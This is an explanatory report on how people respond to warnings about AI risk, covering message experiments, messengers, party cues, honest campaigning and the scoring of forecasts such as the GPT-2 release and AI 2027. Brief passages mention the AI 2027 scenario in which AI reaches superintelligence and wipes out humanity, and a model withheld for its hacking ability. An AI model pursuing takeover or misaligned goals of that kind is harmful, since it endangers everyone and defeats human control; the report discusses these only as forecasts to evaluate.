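| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

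The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough that three or four would look like real effects by chance alone.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. The increase was a quarter of a point, or about 6% of the length of a five-point scale, which seems reasonable for five headlines. Only the lower impact rating in Study 2 suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. That result narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants. In Study 1, the extinction headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because one frightening story about a technology makes its other dangers easier to believe.

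Even after reading about extinction, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, although human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Many participants may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

These results are good evidence against the idea that extinction headlines make people care less about present harms. But participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, so the ratings don't show which one a person with one free evening a month for campaigning would choose. Participants also read the headlines only once. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't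 "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans read excerpts from three articles and answered questions before and after. The 97 people who read about catastrophic risks and major social harms changed their views substantially. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described AI systems in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. This difference in wording had little or no effect. People responded more to what a text said about danger than to the human terms, which critics often blame for exaggerated fears. As in the Zurich studies, they answered immediately after reading, when a change of view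 is easiest to find.

### Money and laws

The Zurich experiments can't show whether institutions get distracted. A foundation's director might remain as worried about bias as before and still move her budget to AI safety because her board wants to fund whatever is in the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise says the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

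*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional claim into three parts: lawmakers focus on future AI, talk of extinction causes that focus, and the focus takes away from work on present harms. The paper finds little support for the argument as a whole and says that attention to immediate harms has in some cases grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

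What happened in the United States in 2023 fits this conclusion. The risk of extinction from AI was in the news that spring, but President Biden's executive order on AI in October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work that focused largely on present harms.

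Growth in funding doesn't rule out the distraction that critics describe, though. Even if funding for work on bias doubled after ChatGPT increased interest in AI, it might have tripled if nobody had mentioned extinction. A few grants from one year are also weak evidence about the long run, since foundations can take years to change their priorities.

Some institutions did concentrate on extreme risks. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than habitat loss. This explanation fits California's SB 53 less well, because it is a state law and its main safety provisions concern catastrophes. Even so, a law about catastrophes displaces a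 law about bias only if legislators would otherwise have passed the law about bias.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, used to argue that warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate. A large loss of attention to present harms therefore looks unlikely, at least in the first years after ChatGPT, but nobody has measured the effect on institutions nearly as well as Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect on individuals.

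### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners usually need people to act on a risk, which is harder than getting them to rate it a little higher. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

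The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw a different set of four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could rate everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

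The result shows how the messages compare, but not whether any of them works. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 20% after the best message and 12% after the worst. Maximum difference scaling could give the same ranking if the worst message instead reduced signatures to 8%. A campaigner would need a control group to find out which is true. Trippenbach and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the Zurich experiments, because extinction headlines can increase concern and still be a weaker call to action than a message about jobs.

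Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could lower the theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did very badly. Different messages about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not as high as those about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
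- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- They remember and respond to things they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper acknowledges that these explanations come from research on other subjects and have not been directly supported by experiments on AI. It also discusses a case that fits poorly with the first explanation, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. The paper suggests that the film had this effect because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, people can respond to a message about mass death when they can picture it, and the lack of familiar examples is probably the more important barrier for AI.

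The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *From catastrophic to concrete* with the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and Blue State, a campaign agency. The writers clearly believe that existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they have an interest in showing that campaigns should be built on audience research like theirs.

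### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment that did include a control group. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. The politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, and worse conditions and fewer jobs in the pessimistic one. The balanced version combined the two. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

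In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No reliable change |

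The pessimistic statement made people want government action but didn't make them more willing to sign anything. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced the potential for mobilisation, although the paper's subtitle attributes this effect to "politicizing AI". The optimistic and pessimistic statements tended to move people who held the opposite view away from it, so disagreement shrank.

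About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, giving people much else to think about. A change in opinion produced by a single message is likely to fade.

People's stated intentions can also be a poor guide to what they do. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when they received a link at the end of the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what would make them act, and the answers probably overstate real action by a similar margin. The ranking of the messages could still be right if people exaggerate equally for all of them.

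Optimists had less success in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. They didn't believe an optimistic script's promises of enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, or the claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The invented politician's promises had some effect, perhaps because they were more modest, although the audiences and the period were also different.

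### Who delivers the message

The same focus groups provide some evidence about messengers. In the first round, the script told conservatives and liberals to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round, details of the break-in at Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

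This fits the earlier finding that people are more willing to warn when there is objective evidence. An event that outsiders have investigated can still persuade an audience that distrusts an executive. However, Engagious also changed the script in other ways between rounds, such as admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction and dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber. The summary also gives no group sizes or scores, so it is useful as a source of ideas but can't show how much the incident itself persuaded people.

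A proper test of messengers would keep the wording the same and change only the named source. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains raw data from an experiment with a design close to this. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. In another experiment, on AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. However, that subject is less contentious than extinction, and neither messenger had an obvious stake in it.

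Scientists may be weaker messengers on AI than on other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. But scientists who call for caution may escape that criticism, since they are asking for the prudence people think their colleagues lack.

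The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one from the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content, so voters may have been responding to the opinions rather than the people.

### Party cues and other people's opinions

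A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what their supporters should think. Circumstantial evidence suggests that these cues affect views of AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties' supporters had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable. Between those dates, a Republican administration took office and embraced the industry.

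*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor than others of moderating AI systems, for example to make them safer or less biased. Their parties' leaders hold the same view. This pattern alone can't show who influenced whom, because leaders also follow their voters and people choose parties that share their values.

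Battiston and colleagues did not state a party for their invented politician, and his statements affected people on the left and right about equally. A useful next step would be to attribute the same warning to a Republican for some participants and a Democrat for others. A similar experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has been registered. It asks participants to think about one part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The experimenters planned to finish collecting answers on 1 November 2026.

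Campaigners can also tell people how many others share a concern. Morales and Samahita's experiment suggested that this can make people a little more willing to speak publicly, but it seems less useful for persuading them to care about AI. For jobs and children, Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages describing a risk worked better than appeals to consensus. Expectations about others may still affect who acts. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, even people who had supported the optimistic petition expected the other two to attract more signatures. This may be why reading an optimistic statement didn't make optimists more willing to sign.

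### Persuasive messages and candid ones

The message tests suggest that a campaigner whose main fear is that AI will kill everyone should talk about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend this, arguing that the same laws could help with both kinds of risk. For example, if a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, those rules could later help catch a much more dangerous system. The paper compares this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy.

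The focus groups provide some support for this. Participants favoured all six policies that Engagious tested, including a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction to win such rules. It also isn't dishonest to stress a real harm that isn't one's greatest worry. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may mention the cost of cigarettes if the patient cares more about money than about cancer.

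People who worry about jobs will want policies that protect jobs. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to support a tax on firms that use robots. Such a tax would do almost nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about children could end with age limits for chatbots, after which the public might consider the problem solved.

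The indirect approach also adds to the silence about extinction, much as experts' softened warnings do. Because the strategy is public, a company that opposes a child safety bill can quote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to suggest that the bill's supporters have a hidden motive. Parents with no interest in superintelligence would then have to defend themselves against that charge.

People who promote AI have the same choice. An executive who expects machines to replace nearly all human work within ten years might present the technology as a way to make office jobs easier, because focus groups didn't believe larger promises. Listeners would then agree to something different from what he is planning.

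A reasonable test is whether the audience would feel cheated on learning what the speaker fears or hopes for most. The doctor passes because her patient already knows she is worried about his lungs. A campaigner can pass too if she talks about jobs first and then says plainly that she also fears something worse. The script that worked best for Engagious did much the same. It began with current problems such as jobs, children and privacy, then turned to the break-in. It went on to future dangers, including the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity, and ended with proposals for regulation. Conservatives and liberals both found it compelling, so candour may weaken a campaign less than the ranking of separate messages suggests.

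## What happens to credibility when predictions are checked

People who warn about AI and people who offer reassurance both risk embarrassment if events seem to prove them wrong. This risk would encourage honest forecasting if audiences checked predictions carefully. But most AI scenarios are hard to check, and careful attempts to do so have mostly tested predictions of how fast AI improves, which is only part of the argument about whether it is dangerous.

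### What quiet years can show

Suppose a researcher correctly estimates a 5% chance of an AI disaster within ten years. There is still a 95% chance that no disaster will happen in that time. If the risk is spread evenly, any single year has about a 99.5% chance of passing without one.

Ten quiet years, like a single false alarm, are therefore only weak evidence against her, and they do little to prove a reassuring colleague right. They are strong evidence against someone who was nearly certain of an early disaster. Suppose she had put the chance of a disaster within those ten years at 90%, her colleague had put it at 0.1%, and a listener thought the two estimates equally likely to be right. After ten quiet years, the listener should give her estimate only about a 9% chance of being right.

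Precautions make the record even harder to interpret. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the result looks just like a false alarm. Anyone checking a warning of extinction has to look at the developments that should come first, such as faster AI progress or smaller accidents.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single forecast of 5% is almost impossible to grade, but a large set of forecasts can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, things she calls 60% likely about 60% of the time, and so on.

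The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose three people each assess the same 20 risks, and two of the disasters happen. A warner who gave every risk a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for each disaster and 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the other 18 risks. Her total is 1.8, an average of 0.09 per risk.

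| Forecast for each of 20 risks | Brier score if two happen | Brier score if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Reassurer, 1% | 0.098 | 0.0001 |
| Alarmist, 60% | 0.340 | 0.360 |

The alarmist scores badly in both cases. If two disasters happen, the warner is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than the reassurer, who told people not to worry about either. The Brier score measures accuracy but not the harm each mistake causes, so a reassurer can give disastrous advice and still get a respectable score.

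Checking estimates of small probabilities also takes many cases. With 20 independent risks, the chance that none happens is 36% if each has a 5% probability, and 82% if each has a 1% probability. With 100 risks, those chances fall to 0.6% and 37%, which is enough to tell the two probabilities apart fairly well. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe 100 independent cases.

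### Whether early alarms use up trust

In 2023, as prominent scientists and executives warned about extinction from AI, some people who shared their concern worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would spend those years enjoying useful products and putting up with the immediate harms that other critics had stressed. By 2028 the warnings would look silly, and politicians who had supported them would be embarrassed, just as the real danger approached. The proposed remedy was to say openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to cooperate with people working on immediate harms.

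The main reply was that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would look back on 2023 as a fuss about nothing. Others doubted this, because impressive systems that help millions of people and kill very few could make the danger harder to believe in. Events have partly supported both views. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by 2025, as the doubters feared, but the subject returned to the front pages in 2026, and many of the people who had warned about it were still in demand.

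People also disagree about whether AI safety campaigners have raised false alarms at all. Some campaigners proposed strict rules for models that now look weak. Those proposals may have been too cautious, but asking for a licence is different from predicting that an unlicensed model will kill people. Some campaigners who favour blunt warnings argue that only technical experts would hold overconfidence against them. Relying on this seems risky, because reporters and officials ask technical experts whether a warning is credible.

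Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends frequent alarms on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She argues that if losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack.

One reply is that false alarms also burden the villagers. Suppose each villager loses 1 unit by answering an alarm, and a wolf attack would lose the shepherd 100 units but each of his neighbours only 10. He should want everyone to come out for any risk above 1%, but they should come out only for risks above 10%. If he keeps calling them out for 5% risks, they will learn to ignore him, and they may then ignore him when the risk is 50%.

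Human extinction would kill everyone, so people have more reason to listen to warnings about it. But precautions would still harm some people more than others. A philosopher would lose very little from a pause in AI development, while a patient waiting for a new drug might lose a great deal. Someone who ignores these losses when she warns of extinction will think her audience irrational when it stops listening.

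### GPT-2 and the jokes about it

The false alarm that critics mention most often dates from February 2019, when OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a program that continues a given text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that large language models might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It also called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

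Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*, François Chollet was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. One researcher complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

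The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blames both OpenAI and the press for headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it had meant only that it couldn't be sure the model was safe, not that the model was known to be dangerous. But its email to journalists mixed news about this model with a general argument about publishing research.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) gave a more sympathetic account. Jeremy Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. He had been warning about their misuse for a while, but found that people paid attention only when they could see a working example. He estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, so withholding it would stop small organisations but not a foreign government. He didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

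OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for a version half the size.

OpenAI reported no misuse of GPT-2 when it released the full model, but the public had only had smaller versions until then, so this is weaker evidence against the original warning than it seems. The warning was also hedged and mostly about future systems, and criminals do now use AI to write scams, so it has held up fairly well as a warning about language models in general. Most people heard it as a warning about GPT-2 in particular, though, and in that sense it was a false alarm.

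People still use the 2019 GPT-2 announcement against later warnings. Dario Amodei co-wrote that announcement, and in April 2026 his company, Anthropic, declined to release a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treated this as a repeat of the 2019 routine, especially after Anthropic began selling the model with added safeguards. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that an earlier Anthropic model had already found more than 500 unknown security flaws.

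This time, though, outsiders had tested the claim. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) reports that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that no model could do them at all before April 2025. The defences in the tests were very weak, so the result doesn't show what Mythos could do to a well-protected bank. It is still better evidence than anyone had in 2019, and people who dismiss the warning because of GPT-2 are ignoring it.

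### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. It describes AI taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence within 2027, and in one ending AI wipes out humanity. It also contains many predictions that readers can check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the first predictions from its own scenario. It concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The best model scored 74.5% on a test of programming ability by the middle of 2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading company's lead seemed to be two months at most, compared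 with the three to nine months in the scenario.

The grade depends on the averaging method. Progress on the median prediction was 84% of the forecast pace, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category and got the lower figure. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method. On the length of programming task that AI can complete, progress was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' model, but 66% when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. For AI's contribution to research, a co-author explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a revised view of the starting point.

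At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power slows as the authors expect. That would be a modest error for a forecast of this kind, but the grading can't settle whether the jump will come at all. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim about whether an AI shares human goals the way they can grade a test score. The frightening part of the scenario depends on such claims.

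The title of *AI 2027* may damage its authors' credibility more than their errors do. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they accepted a less likely story in exchange for specific detail. If ten independent details are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 35%. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If 2028 begins without a superintelligence, many people will still say that the forecast failed.

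According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years was mostly right, though he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. OpenAI had also worried about such propaganda in 2019.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a skeptic, includes the prediction that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027, beyond scares that come from hype. Whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face already refutes this depends on what counts as scary, so reassurances need precise wording as much as warnings do.

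### How expert forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but more cautious forecasters have underestimated progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters also answered short-term questions, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

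| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four surprises probably all happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. The forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies, such as clean hydrogen, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

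Tournament participants who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about extinction as those who did badly, so the results don't show that the people who feared AI most have earned more trust. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Later forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the institute, infers that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model had solved five.

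Forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly have done better on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests of AI ability, but much too low on the combined revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion). They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. People who are deeply worried about a risk may overestimate how soon others will share the worry.

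### Who pays for a wrong prediction

Each year, Taylor collects AI forecasts by named people and marks those that have come due. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she marked mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she marked false. Miles Brundage had expected AI to become capable in 2025 of causing an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which she thought was likely false. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year.

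The skeptics appear to have done well that year, but Taylor warns that her sample is uneven, because people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. A skeptic who says that next year will be much like this one is making a safer prediction. Many well-known reassurances can't be scored. LeCun's joke contained no forecast, and Andrew Ng's view in 2025 that human-level AI was "still decades away or longer" will take decades to confirm, though it could be refuted sooner.

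Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar complaint about warners in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The complaint is fair when a warner won't say what evidence would lower their risk estimate, and it applies equally to a reassurer who treats every new ability as unimpressive once AI has it.

None of these scorecards records how a mistake affected the person who made it. Amodei now runs one of the leading AI companies, and LeCun founded another company, so neither the 2019 warning nor the ridicule of it seems to have ended a career. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". The superforecasters who gave the mathematics medal a 2.3% chance appear only as a group average, so nobody can embarrass them individually.

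For most skeptics, the harm from being proved wrong may be mainly personal. One reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* admitted not wanting "the ego hit" of having been wrong about AI safety. But famous people are a poor guide to how much a mistake can hurt someone, because a list of notable predictions wouldn't include a junior researcher whose reputation never recovered from a failed warning or a careless reassurance.

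### Remedies that people have tried

In experiments, stating a probability protects people who warn of a risk from some of the blame, but it makes them accountable only if they also define the event and give a deadline. Most published values of p(doom) lack at least one of these. Someone could later score a forecast such as "a 10% chance by 2035 that an AI system causes more than 1,000 deaths" as part of a set of forecasts.

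Anonymous surveys protect people better but make them less accountable. Nobody can check whether the researcher who wrote 25% in 2016 has been right about anything since. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly solves this by questioning the same people repeatedly, so that the organisers can compare each person's answers with events. It also comes closest to the routine questioning that Caviola and colleagues proposed, because experts are asked for their views and don't have to decide to raise an alarm. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's importance in 2040 that they had first answered nine months earlier. Both groups had raised their estimates, though most individuals had moved only a little. But panellists volunteer, and many of the questions are about progress and business, whereas Caviola and colleagues' proposal would oblige experts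 to report dangers.

In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out an error in how the institute had reported its panel's forecasts. People had estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, but the institute reported those shares as probabilities. The two can differ greatly. If everyone is sure that 60% of the panel will choose "slow progress", the chance that it will be the most common choice is close to 100%. The institute revised its report, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*.

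Another approach is to agree in advance on levels of alarm. A reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* suggested copying counter-terrorism, where each alert level has its own planned response, so that a slight danger leads to a small precaution. OpenAI has used such levels for its models since 2023. Epoch AI's forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high" in 2025, and it did. But the company sets its own levels and can change the scale. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, so no one could check the forecasters' predictions about it.

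Public scoring works best for short-term questions. ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters and the public. Since March 2026, it has reported a version of the Brier score on which always guessing even odds earns 50% and perfect forecasts earn 100%. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

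The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about that risk. This is a better test than waiting for a disaster, because both groups have to say in advance what they would learn from each result, and neither can later claim to have expected whatever happened. The next questions from the 2022 tournament also fall due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
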